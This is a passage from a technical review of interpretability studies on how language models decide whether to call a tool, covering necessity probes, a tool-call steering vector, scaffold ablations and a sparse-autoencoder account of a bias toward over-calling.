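The necessity probe uses the hidden states of all layers at the last prompt token. Sun and colleagues trained it on 900 tasks, labelled separately for each model, and tested it on 2,250 others. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across the six models. A probe on the middle layer alone reached 0.84 to 0.92, and 90 training examples were enough for more than 0.81.

Their method, Probe&Prefill, uses this reading to influence the reply:

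1. The software saves the hidden states from the model's pass over the prompt, which the model has to make anyway.
2. The probe turns them into a probability p that the model needs a tool.
3. The software writes the opening sentence of the reply. If p is below a chosen threshold, the sentence is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it is "I need to use a tool for this question."

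The model continues from that sentence and can still do the opposite. Raising the threshold makes the first sentence more common and so tends to reduce calls. With a threshold of 0.5, the results on the single-step tasks were:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Calls, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 2,709 → 2,128 | 88.2% → 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 2,118 → 1,309 | 89.2% → 88.5% |
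| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 2,211 → 1,227 | 93.7% → 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 2,404 → 1,155 | 94.1% → 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 3,708 → 2,381 | 79.5% → 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 4,377 → 2,871 | 83.1% → 88.3% |

On average, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. But accuracy fell by almost ten points for Llama-3.1-8B, which often did not follow the opening sentence. For that model, the plain instruction to use tools sparingly gave higher accuracy (81.4%) than any version of Probe&Prefill that Sun and colleagues tested.

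The gain for Llama-3.3-70B probably has little to do with the probe. The threshold determines which sentence the software inserts at the start of the reply, but the model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2%, and its calls between 2,804 and 2,976, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The two sentences seem to have helped this model about equally.

The evidence that the probe's reading itself helps therefore comes mainly from the Qwen models. For Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues replaced only the probe, using three signals from the model's output instead. The first was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, that it could answer without tools. The second was the probability of the tool-call token at the first output position, which is essentially the score that Chen and colleagues use. The third was the probability that the model answers "No" when asked whether it can solve the task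 without tools.

At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the yes-or-no question and 85.6% with the tool-call token. Stated confidence took few distinct values, but at a similar call rate it was also less accurate than the probe (82.4% at 0.52 calls per task, against 84.8% at 0.46). The probe was less accurate than the other methods only at the most aggressive setting, where it also made the fewest calls. The probe had a clear advantage in this comparison because it was the only method trained on labelled outcomes (900 of them).

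Sun and colleagues also trained a probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of whether the model could solve them. Qwen3-4B reached 85.5% accuracy with 0.64 calls per task when guided by this difficulty probe, and 88.5% with 0.58 calls when guided by the necessity probe. Labels based on the model's own successes seem to add about three percentage points, although the difficulty probe also had fewer training examples and saw no medium tasks. The difficulty probe alone provided much of the benefit, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the necessity probe may still rely on visible signs of difficulty.

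### How often need and action disagree

Cheng and colleagues compared whether models needed a tool with whether they called one. They gave the models a calculator for their arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A mismatch is either a missed call, where the model needed the tool but answered directly, or an unneeded call. The table shows each type as a share of all requests.

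| Model | Arithmetic: missed, unneeded, total | TruthfulQA: missed, unneeded, total |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5%, 38.2%, 41.7% | 17.9%, 13.2%, 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5%, 12.0%, 26.5% | 18.7%, 23.1%, 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1%, 8.4%, 38.5% | 15.9%, 14.9%, 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0%, 15.0%, 54.0% | 20.1%, 12.7%, 32.8% |

No single bias explains these errors. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often, but it skipped more necessary searches than it made unnecessary ones. The strict ten-out-of-ten label inflates the number of missed calls somewhat, because a model that answers directly and is usually right still counts as having missed one. Even so, the models' actions bear little relation to need, with Matthews correlations of only −0.07 to 0.23, calculated from the counts behind the table. On TruthfulQA, all four models would have matched their own need better by never searching.

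Cheng and colleagues' action probe worked almost everywhere, as the previous section described. Their necessity probe worked at many middle and late layers on arithmetic, but much less well on TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.1-70B, which they added as a check on scale, the necessity probe reached a correlation of at least 0.4 at 86% of the tested positions on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA. The figures for the action probe were 99% and 90%.

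They also compared the two probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the two Qwen models, the vectors were fairly well aligned at some intermediate positions on arithmetic. The similarity fell close to zero in the late layers at the last token, just before the model starts to write. At the final layer of the 70B model, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

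Cheng and colleagues located the errors by comparing three things for each request: the measured need for a tool, the necessity probe's prediction at the last token and final layer, and whether the model called a tool. If the prediction was right but the model acted against it, they counted a failure to turn knowledge into action. If the prediction was wrong and the model acted in line with it, they counted a failure to recognize the need. The first kind was far more common in both models they traced, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Many mismatches occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they ruled out uncertainty as the main cause. They call the pattern a knowing-doing gap.

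In the final experiment, the software forced a tool-call token on held-out requests when the probe predicted that a tool was needed, and blocked the token otherwise. This reduced mismatches by 35% to 77% in relative terms. For Qwen3-8B, they fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 37.8% to 14.8% on arithmetic and from 28.7% to 15.9% on TruthfulQA.

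Since the probe's prediction now determines the action, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. The largest reduction, for Qwen3-8B, is the least impressive because the model needed the calculator on only about 14% of the problems, so removing the calculator would also have cut the mismatch to about 14%. The probe did much better than a fixed rule for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, where never calling the tool would have left about 41% of requests mismatched. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether the forced decisions led to more correct answers.

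### Does the model know?

The tracing result follows largely from how the researchers trained the probe. They trained it to predict their label for need, but nobody trained the model's actions to match that label. Suppose that need and action disagree on 40 of 100 requests, and that the probe predicts need correctly on 36 of those 40. Need and action are both yes-or-no, so the action contradicts the probe in all 36 cases, and the method counts them as failures to act on knowledge. It counts the other four as failures to recognize the need. The share of errors assigned to "doing" is therefore the probe's accuracy on the mismatched requests.

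An equally accurate classifier that saw only the text of the problem would produce the same result, and that would not be evidence of what the model knows. For the same reason, a probe output near 1 shows that the probe is confident, but the model may not be.

Such a text classifier might do well on arithmetic. The problems range from sums like 21 + 59 to products like 867 × 671 and chains of up to 39 terms, so counting the digits and operators would separate many easy problems from hard ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is why the need for a tool is easier to detect on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA, where the wording is less informative. Many of When2Tool's hard tasks also contain recognizable wording, such as invented names like "Taskforce Nimbus-73" or hash functions labelled "custom". Neither study reports a classifier trained on the words alone.

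In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict three properties of a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. Across four models, the probes predicted all three correctly for 92% to 95% of requests, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers given only the text.

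Choo and colleagues also wrote requests with misleading wording. One stated that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables and asked how many it listed, which sounds like it needs an inventory lookup but contains its own answer. On these requests, the probes fell to about 60% and the text classifiers to between 36% and 39%. Hidden states therefore hold more than the text classifiers could extract, although wording still strongly influences the probes. Because the labels describe the request and are the same for every model, they cannot show that a model represents its own limits.

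Predicting whether a particular model will fail is closer to predicting whether it needs a tool, and simple measures of difficulty predict failure well. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports a test on 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A predictor that used only whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded reached an AUROC of 0.873. Published probes of internal states score between 0.79 and 0.95 on comparable tasks. A high AUROC on its own is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the problem's difficulty.

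A better control is to make the same prediction from a different model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly, using either the model's own states or another model's. The model's own states gave no consistent advantage on the full test sets. The models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, which could hide an advantage, so Ashuach and colleagues also looked at only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those, a model's own states did slightly better for factual questions, closing about 5% of the distance to a perfect score, but gave no advantage for mathematics.

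*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for larger models. After training on the task, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes decoded how hard a problem is for people, estimated from people's success on it, more easily than they decoded the model's own success rate.

None of these studies gave the models tools, but they are directly relevant to the knowing-doing gap. The necessity probe works best on arithmetic, where a model's hidden states seem to hold little special information about its own ability, and less well on factual questions, where they seem to hold some.

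The near-zero cosine similarity is not strong evidence of separate mechanisms either. Two probes can have weight vectors at right angles and still always give the same output. This can happen when two entries in the hidden state always hold the same number and each probe uses a different one. Choo and colleagues found similarly small cosines between their own probes and cautioned that this does not establish that the three properties are independent. In Cheng and colleagues' data, need and action were also almost uncorrelated, and probes trained to predict unrelated labels will often have unrelated weights.

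When Cheng and colleagues asked each model whether it needed a tool before it handled the request, the results looked more like a failure to judge the need correctly than a failure to act on that judgment. The models' answers predicted actual need poorly, with Matthews correlations between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. But on arithmetic, three of the four models acted against their own answer in at most about 5% of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 20%. Writing down an answer may have committed the models to it, and the extra question changed what they did on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems, so the test does not show what they would have believed without being asked.

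*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also attributes unnecessary calls partly to models misjudging what they can answer without tools. Training models to recognize the limits of their knowledge cut tool use by 82.8% and improved accuracy. The paper's second cause is training that rewards only correct final answers, which does nothing to discourage unnecessary calls. Balancing the rewards removed 66.7% of these calls in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Both results are possible even if the models didn't know the calls were unnecessary.

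There is still some evidence for a signal about the model itself. Sun and colleagues' probe separated solvable from unsolvable tasks within each difficulty level, with an AUROC of at least 0.83, although the environments within a level also differ in how often models succeed. The probe also worked in environments left out of its training, and labels based on the model's own attempts worked better than difficulty labels. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict correctness from the question alone. Models were much more likely to reply "I don't know" when the probe's score indicated a coming error. This links the signal to the models' behavior, at least on factual questions, since the probes generalized poorly to mathematical reasoning.

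The improved decisions on unseen requests show that the hidden states contain useful information about whether a tool is needed, but not that the model treats this information as a judgment about itself. An outside classifier with the same accuracy would improve decisions just as much.

### Experiments that could settle it

One way to separate the two readings is to find cases where they predict different things. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) did this for probes of answer correctness, using right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Probes trained on correctness often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher, so they tracked the model's judgement more than actual correctness. Lu read the states after the model had answered, but the same design would work for tool necessity. A probe that reads the model's belief about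 whether it needs a tool should repeat the model's mistakes, for example by predicting that no tool is needed where the model is overconfident.

A more direct test would change what the model can do and leave the request as it is. Researchers could fine-tune the model on the answers to half of When2Tool's questions about invented entities. For the other half, they would teach it other facts about the entities, so that all the names became equally familiar. They would then apply the probe they had trained before the fine-tuning. If the probe detects the model's own ability, it should stop predicting that a tool is needed only for the questions whose answers the model has learned. If it responds to surface features of the question, its predictions should be about the same for both halves.

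That would show what the signal represents, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers would have to steer along the necessity direction and compare the effects with those of steering along random directions and a difficulty direction. Cheng and colleagues steered only along the action direction, which corrected between 66% and 100% of the mismatched cases. They argue that steering along the necessity direction would not be meaningful, because no output faithfully shows what a model believes. But researchers can observe calls, stated confidence and "I don't know" replies. If steering along the necessity direction changed the model's confidence and its admissions of ignorance but not its calls, "knowing without doing" would be a fair description. If it changed none of them, the probe would have found information that the model does not use to judge its own limits.

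## How the prompt and the request produce the decision to call

A hidden state can predict a call without showing how the prompt led to it. Gong and colleagues have traced that process in the most detail, in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. They conclude that the scaffold makes a call likely by default and that some requests suppress the call.

### One verb changes the reply

Gong and colleagues built 500 pairs of prompts from four collections of programming problems, using 300 pairs for the analysis and holding out 200 for testing. Each prompt contains a coding task and a single tool, `write_file`. The two prompts in a pair differ only in their verb. One has an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write) and the other an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). For example, the model calls the tool when one request asks it to save a function body in a file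 called solve.py, but answers in text when "Save" is changed to "Explore".

The researchers kept a pair of prompts only if the execution prompt led to a call and the analysis prompt led to text. This selection partly explains the near-perfect contrast in the later experiments. It also means the pairs can't show how often the verb in an ordinary prompt determines whether the model calls a tool.

The effect of a verb also depends on which tool is available. With `write_file` available, the model called it for 100% of "Write" requests and 4% of "Review" requests. When Gong and colleagues offered `submit_review` instead, the model called it for 100% of "Review" requests but also for 34% of "Write" requests. This suggests that the model mostly calls when the request matches what the tool does, and does not simply respond to a fixed list of action words.

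### The tool-call vector

To find where the verb takes effect, Gong and colleagues copied the hidden state from an execution run into the matching analysis run, one layer and position at a time. This restored the call when they copied the state at the verb in early layers or at the last prompt token in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, copying at the last prompt token restored the call on 100% of the held-out analysis prompts.

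They next averaged the difference between the paired states over the 300 training pairs:

μΔ = mean(h on execution prompt − h on analysis prompt), at layer 24 and the last prompt token

They call μΔ the tool-call vector. Adding it once to the analysis prompts turned every held-out reply into a call, and subtracting it from the execution prompts turned every call into text. Two scores compare the change in the tool-call token's logit with the original gap between the two kinds of prompt:

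sufficiency = (logit after adding μΔ − analysis logit) / (execution logit − analysis logit)

necessity = (execution logit − logit after subtracting μΔ) / (execution logit − analysis logit)

The original gap is 7.17. Adding the vector raised the average logit on analysis prompts by 7.39, for a sufficiency of 1.03. Subtracting it lowered the average on execution prompts by 7.48, for a necessity of 1.04. "Necessity" is a strong word for the second result, which does not show that every call depends on this direction. Subtracting the vector moves an execution state to where analysis states normally lie, so the result shows only that a state in that region prevents a call.

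Gong and colleagues also fitted separate vectors at neighbouring layers on another set of pairs. At layer 22, the vector induced calls on 82% of analysis prompts but failed to suppress them on 46% of execution prompts. Layer 24 was the first at which the vector was fully effective at both inducing and suppressing calls. A random vector of equal length rarely had any effect, although at layer 24 it induced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts. The same μΔ also changes calls in other domains and, less reliably, in τ²-Bench conversations.

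The layers at which differences appear help separate the content of a request from the decision to call a tool. At the last prompt token, a probe could tell execution prompts from analysis prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 1. But the two kinds of state hardly differed along μΔ in the first fifteen layers, and the gap rose sharply only in layers 20 to 23. With the logit lens, which applies the output weights to intermediate states, the difference in the tool-call token's score became clear only around layer 27. On these pairs, a probe on an early layer would therefore predict the reply almost perfectly just by detecting the verb.

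### What the scaffold contributes

Gong and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold to see why the model calls a tool at all. They measured the average probability of the tool-call token for analysis verbs and for supposedly neutral verbs (consider, handle, take, use and process).

| Parts of the scaffold present | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schema, format template | 0.8486 | 0.0038 |
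| Role instructions, format template | 0.9521 | 0.4108 |
| Role instructions, unrelated text as long as the schema, format template | 0.7311 | 0.1553 |
| Format template only | 1.0000 | 0.9952 |
| Role instructions, tool schema | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 |

The format template, which shows the model how to write a call, creates the tendency to call. On its own, it makes a call almost certain whatever verb the request uses. The tool schema makes the model sensitive to the request's wording, and replacing the schema with unrelated text of the same length preserves only part of that sensitivity.

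With only the template present, the model opens a call even though the prompt lists no tool. This looks more like a strong tendency to follow a particular format than a judgment that a tool would help. The template contains the tool-call token, so the model may partly be copying it. Removing the template also removes the instructions for writing a call, and the measurement would miss any call the model attempted in another format.

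Behavioural results from other models also suggest that such instructions matter. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured call rates under several wordings of the same tasks. On its graph tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's call rate varied by 99 percentage points between wordings. The variation disappeared when every wording ended in the same sentence instead of its own output-format clause. The same change slightly increased the variation for Qwen3-8B. Moving the tool description into the system message, however, raised Qwen3-8B's call rate on molecule tasks to 100% under every wording.

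The tendency to call also depends on whether the request contains a task. With the full scaffold in place, Qwen3-8B never called a tool in response to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. It called a tool on 32.3% of coding tasks with no verb in front, 86.7% with a neutral verb, 100% with an execution verb and 0% with an analysis verb.

These figures complicate the claim that execution verbs only preserve a default that analysis verbs suppress. Compared with neutral verbs, execution verbs add 13 points and analysis verbs remove 87. But compared with the bare task, execution verbs add 68 points and analysis verbs remove 32. The neutral verbs, "handle" and "process", already ask the model to do something, so they may not be a neutral baseline.

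### How analysis requests suppress the call

Most of the gap along μΔ comes from MLP blocks. In layers 20 to 23 they supply 77.7% of what the network adds to it, and attention heads supply 22.3%. The MLP block in layer 23 alone adds 22.5, while the full gap at layer 24 is about 60. (For the choice among tools, the pattern differs by model: Wu and colleagues found that the strongest single heads in Gemma 3 4B had more effect than its strongest MLP blocks.)

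Gong and colleagues tested these MLP blocks by swapping their outputs between the paired prompts. Giving analysis prompts the outputs from execution prompts raised their call rate from 3.0% to 95.0%. When they then reset only the state's position along μΔ, the call rate fell to 0%, which is good evidence that the blocks affect the decision through this direction.

In the reverse swap, execution prompts that received the analysis outputs still produced calls 93.0% of the time, even though their states had moved about three quarters of the way toward the analysis states along μΔ. The boundary between calling and answering therefore seems to lie close to the analysis states. This would also explain why a random push induced calls on some analysis prompts but rarely prevented them on execution prompts.

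To see what the MLP blocks respond to, Gong and colleagues split their outputs into transcoder features and gave each a contribution score:

κ = (mean activation on execution prompts − mean activation on analysis prompts) × (projection of the feature's direction onto μΔ)

Suppose a feature's activation averages 0.5 on execution prompts and 2.0 on analysis prompts, and its projection is −3, so it pushes against a call. Its score is (0.5 − 2.0) × (−3) = 4.5. The score is positive because the feature pushes against a call more strongly on analysis prompts, which widens the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

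The absolute values of the scores sum to 9.54 for features that are more active on analysis prompts and 4.79 for those more active on execution prompts, a ratio of about two to one. This is not exactly the ratio of suppressing to promoting features, because some features that are more active on analysis prompts push toward a call. But the difference between the totals equals the net suppressing contribution minus the net promoting one. Nearly all of this difference comes from layer 23, since the totals for layers 20 to 22 combined are almost equal, at 3.56 and 3.36.

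The features may also miss much of what the MLP blocks do. By the definitions above, the feature scores in layer 23 should add up to roughly 22.5, the contribution of that layer's MLP block, but even their absolute values total only 7.4. Unless the two figures are on different scales, the features account for at most a third of the block's effect, and the rest could have a different balance of suppression and promotion.

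Gong and colleagues used fixed rules to label features by the tokens they promote and the requests that activate them. The group with the largest total has 115 features associated with analysis requests and with not acting. One feature in layer 23 promotes words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing", and is most active on prompts that begin with "Discuss" or "Explore".

They then set five of the strongest suppressing features to zero. The call rate on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, while zeroing five random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. So the five strong features suppress calls, but zeroing them closed only about 9% of the gap along μΔ. The rest of the suppression must involve many other features or parts of the MLP output that the transcoders miss.

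### From the vector to the first token

After layer 24, the network has to turn this state into a high score for the tool-call token. Direct logit attribution identified three attention heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, that contribute more to that score on execution prompts than on analysis prompts. They also attend more to the format template and less to the role instructions on execution prompts. Adding μΔ at layer 24 raised their contributions on analysis prompts close to the execution level. The strongest head's contribution rose from 11.1 to 24.4, compared with 24.6 on execution prompts.

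These heads respond to the decision, but they influence it less than their direct contributions suggest. Gong and colleagues copied single heads' outputs from execution runs into analysis runs. Copying the layer 29 head's output turned 17.8% of the text replies into calls, while the two layer 33 heads turned 4.9% and 0%. A layer 25 head that contributes almost nothing directly to the token's score turned 36.9%, presumably by affecting later components. Single MLP blocks had larger effects, up to 49.7% for the layer 34 block.

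Removing heads can also be misleading. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) studied the related question of how a coding agent picks where in the code to look first. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, every set of heads that affected this choice was also needed for writing any tool call. The researchers therefore could not distinguish a specific effect from general damage at that size, though they could at 32 billion parameters.

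Gong and colleagues identified a feature in the layer 34 MLP block, F109925, that is most active at the boundaries of tool schemas and promotes the tool-call token. Its average activation was 124 on execution prompts, 68 on analysis prompts and 126 on analysis prompts after they added μΔ. Setting the feature to its execution value on analysis prompts produced calls on 37.0% of them, almost as many as copying the output of the whole block (41.0%). A control feature produced calls on 6.5%. F109925 seems to help open a call in the right format once the earlier layers favour one, but the evidence does not suggest that it computes whether a tool would be useful.

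*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. Here too, the features that best separated tool prompts from general text mostly detected format, namely the call template. Strengthening just one of them raised the share of replies that named a listed tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. But this share is easy to raise, since merely passing the trained model's activations through the crosscoder increased it from 19% to 50% on average. The same procedure made the base model name a suitable tool in 6.8% of replies without ever producing the call format, which suggests that naming a tool and opening a call are partly separate.

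### What recurs in other models

Gong and colleagues repeated the main steps on six more models. The last column is the ratio of the unsigned κ total for features more active on analysis prompts to the unsigned κ total for features more active on execution prompts.

| Model | Layer used | Calls restored by patching | Sufficiency | Necessity | Ratio of κ totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 100% | 0.97 | 0.71 | 3.26 |
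| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 100% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 99% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 93.5% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 2.11 |

The ratio is above 1 in every model. MLP blocks contribute more than attention heads in the five models where Gong and colleagues measured this. All seven models have heads that attend more to the scaffold on execution prompts.

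The localisation is less informative for the two Qwen3.5 models because layer 31 of 32 is the last one (numbering starts at zero), and copying the full state just before it should restore the call. The detailed ablation of the scaffold and the tests of single features cover only Qwen3-8B.

Even for Qwen3-8B, the account does not identify a complete circuit. One automated search found 18 components whose execution outputs fully restored the call score on analysis prompts, but random sets of 18 restored 98% of it. A second search ranked the connections between components. The top 2,000 connections included all 18 components but recovered none of the effect. Recovering 81% took 100,000 connections among 1,075 components, most of the network. μΔ is therefore a useful summary of a widely distributed computation, but how the network combines the scaffold with the meaning of a request remains unclear.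 Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their analysis of how the vector forms relies on selected coding pairs under one scaffold.

### Over-calling as a built-in offset

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the When2Call items where the right response is either a tool call or a question about missing details. The models called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that required one, but correctly avoided calling one in only 2% to 42% of the others.

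For each model they trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from a middle or late layer. They then looked for features that differ at the last prompt token between cases where the model called a tool and cases where it asked for information. This gave a set of call features, C, and a set of no-call features, N. Five or fewer of these features usually predicted the reply almost as well as a probe on the whole hidden state. Shi and colleagues summarise the two sets in a margin:

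m = (mean activation of the features in C) − (mean activation of the features in N)

and fit the probability of a call as

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

β₀ was positive in all six models, whereas it would be zero if only the balance between the two sets mattered. A model with m = 0 was therefore more likely to call than to ask. The neutral point, m* = −β₀/β, was below zero, so the no-call features had to be more active than the call features before the model was equally likely to do either. Shi and colleagues call this an intrinsic bias toward calling.

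For Qwen3.5-4B, β was about 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, so m* was −0.53 and the probability of a call at m = 0 was 0.89. On requests with missing details, the average margin was −0.165, so the no-call features slightly outweighed the call features, but the formula gives a call probability of 0.81 at that margin.

### Does zero mean neutral?

This argument assumes that a unit of average activation in C should count exactly as much as a unit in N, which nothing in the network guarantees. Suppose a model is undecided when the averages are 1.0 for C and 1.5 for N, so that m* is −0.5. If the researchers had doubled the number of N features by adding ones that were inactive in this state, the average for N would be 0.75. The same state would then have a margin of +0.25, and the model would appear biased against calling.

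Shi and colleagues limit this problem by giving every feature direction the same length, so that equal activations add equally long vectors to the hidden state. But vectors of equal length can still affect the decision by different amounts. They also ran several controls:

- They varied the number of features in each set from 5 to 30. The neutral point stayed below zero in 35 of 36 combinations of model and set size.
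- They retrained the autoencoders with other layers, sparsity levels and random seeds. Together with the originals, 34 of 36 settings agreed.
- They rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, or divided the margin by the sum of the two averages. All 18 combinations of model and margin agreed, including those with the original margin.

The last of these methods tests the zero point only weakly, because dividing by the sum does not move m = 0. The other controls make it unlikely that the sign of the offset is an artifact of one autoencoder or one feature count. The size of the offset is less stable. For Ministral-3-8B, the estimated probability of a call at m = 0 ranged from 0.43 to 0.91 across the settings.

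Shi and colleagues deliberately did not centre the margin. Centring it by subtracting a constant c would change the offset to β₀ + βc, and zero would mark the average case in the data instead of equal activation. That is a fair reason not to centre, but it also means that β₀ is meaningful only to the extent that a margin of zero is.

Even with these controls, β₀ also reflects how common calls are in the data if the margin is an imperfect measure of what drives the decision. The Qwen3.5-4B data contained 1,889 calls and 419 requests for information. In logistic regression, weighting the two groups equally lowers the constant by about the logarithm of their ratio, here 1.5, which would reduce β₀ from 2.1 to 0.6 and the probability at m = 0 from 0.89 to 0.65. For Gemma-3-4B, which called a tool about 14 times as often as it asked for information, β₀ would become negative. This adjustment may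 remove too much, because a real bias toward calling would also make calls more common. Still, it suggests that the offsets may be considerably smaller than the fitted values.

### Removing the offset

If the offset causes over-calling, cancelling it should help. Shi and colleagues calculate the shift in the margin that would do this:

β(m + δ) + β₀ = βm, so δ = −β₀/β

The intervention adds a vector throughout the reply. This vector should shift the margin by δ, with four fifths of the shift coming from weakening the call features and one fifth from strengthening the no-call features. The results below are averages over several feature counts.

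| Model | No-call accuracy | Call accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.8% → 51.1% | 96.0% → 91.8% | 69.8% → 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.6% → 54.6% | 96.5% → 91.7% | 69.9% → 75.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.3% → 9.4% | 98.6% → 89.8% | 55.2% → 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% → 5.6% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 57.1% → 57.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 34.7% → 45.9% | 91.7% → 86.7% | 66.0% → 68.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.7% → 45.8% | 92.0% → 89.9% | 69.3% → 70.1% |

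No-call accuracy rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, but overall accuracy rose in only four. In the two Gemma models, correct and incorrect calls had similar margins, so shifting the margin could do little to separate them. In the other models, most of the calls that disappeared had low margins, and the function names and arguments of the remaining calls were about as accurate as before.

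This supports the claim that the features influence calling, but it is weaker evidence for the offset, because any push away from calling would probably prevent some right calls as well as some wrong ones. Multiplying the no-call features by 1.5 raised Qwen3.5-4B's overall accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the calculated correction, and did slightly better than the correction on Ministral-3-8B. On 100 items from ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, the correction averaged 83.75% overall accuracy across four models, and an ordinary difference-of-means vector averaged 82.75%. The evidence for the offset would be stronger if accuracy peaked near δ in a test of many strengths.

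The correction also left at least about half of the no-call cases wrong in every model. Switching on Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning mode helped more, raising no-call accuracy from 36% to 59% with almost no loss of call accuracy. Reasoning lowered the average margin on requests with missing details from −0.165 to −0.584, just past the neutral point, but did not shrink the estimated offset. Many of the errors without reasoning therefore seem to occur because the model only weakly recognizes that details are missing, and a constant offset makes these errors worse.

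### Can both accounts be true?

Gong and colleagues describe a tendency that comes from the scaffold, while Shi and colleagues describe a constant in the decision rule. These are compatible, and the constant may partly be the scaffold's effect seen from another angle. As a simplification, suppose the log-odds of a call were a sum:

log-odds of a call = effect of the scaffold + effect of the request

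The tools differ between When2Call items, but the instructions for formatting a call stay the same for each model. The effect of these instructions would be nearly constant across the data, so any part of it that the chosen features missed would end up in the offset, β₀. Shi and colleagues call this offset "activation-independent", but their fit shows only that it does not depend on the activations in m. It could still come from other activations, including ones produced by the format template.

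Both studies also find that the boundary between calling and not calling lies on the no-call side. In Qwen3-8B, execution prompts mostly still led to calls after their states had moved most of the way toward the analysis states. In the models that Shi and colleagues studied, the no-call features had to exceed the call features before the model became undecided. However, one study measures restraint on requests to discuss or review code, and the other on requests with missing details. Both studies include Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, but neither tests whether the same features hold back the call in the two situations.

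The accounts would conflict if the constant β₀ did not depend on the prompt. Gong and colleagues' ablation makes that unlikely for Qwen3-8B, because the tendency to call almost vanished without the format template. Refitting β₀ under different format templates would test this directly. If β₀ changed with the template, that would point to the template as its source, whereas a stable β₀ would suggest that the model's weights produce a bias towards calling regardless of the instructions.

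### Why over-calling varies between tasks

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Qwen3-8B over-called the calculator and under-called the search tool. A single constant cannot explain errors in both directions, so the difference must come from either the request or the particular tool.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, find that models may call an unsuitable tool because the request supplies values for its fields. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the only tool checks games for the Nintendo Switch. The tool has fields for the title and region, and the request fills both. Five models called unsuitable tools of this kind in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.16% when the researchers paired requests with random tools. The rate rose as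 high as 90.4% with more matching fields.

Replacing one matching field with an unrelated one reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong calls by 58%, so the match contributes to the error. Liu and colleagues traced these errors to two competing sets of attention connections, one that checks whether the tool serves the user's goal and another that matches details of the request to the tool's fields. Rebalancing the two sets removed about 80% of the errors. This role for attention is consistent with the large role of MLP blocks in Gong and colleagues' results, because an MLP block at the last prompt token can use information about the request and the tool only after attention has brought it there.

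Matching fields can also fit into the offset account if they raise the margin m. Since these models almost never called randomly paired tools, any constant push toward calling was too weak to cause errors by itself when the request and tool had little in common.

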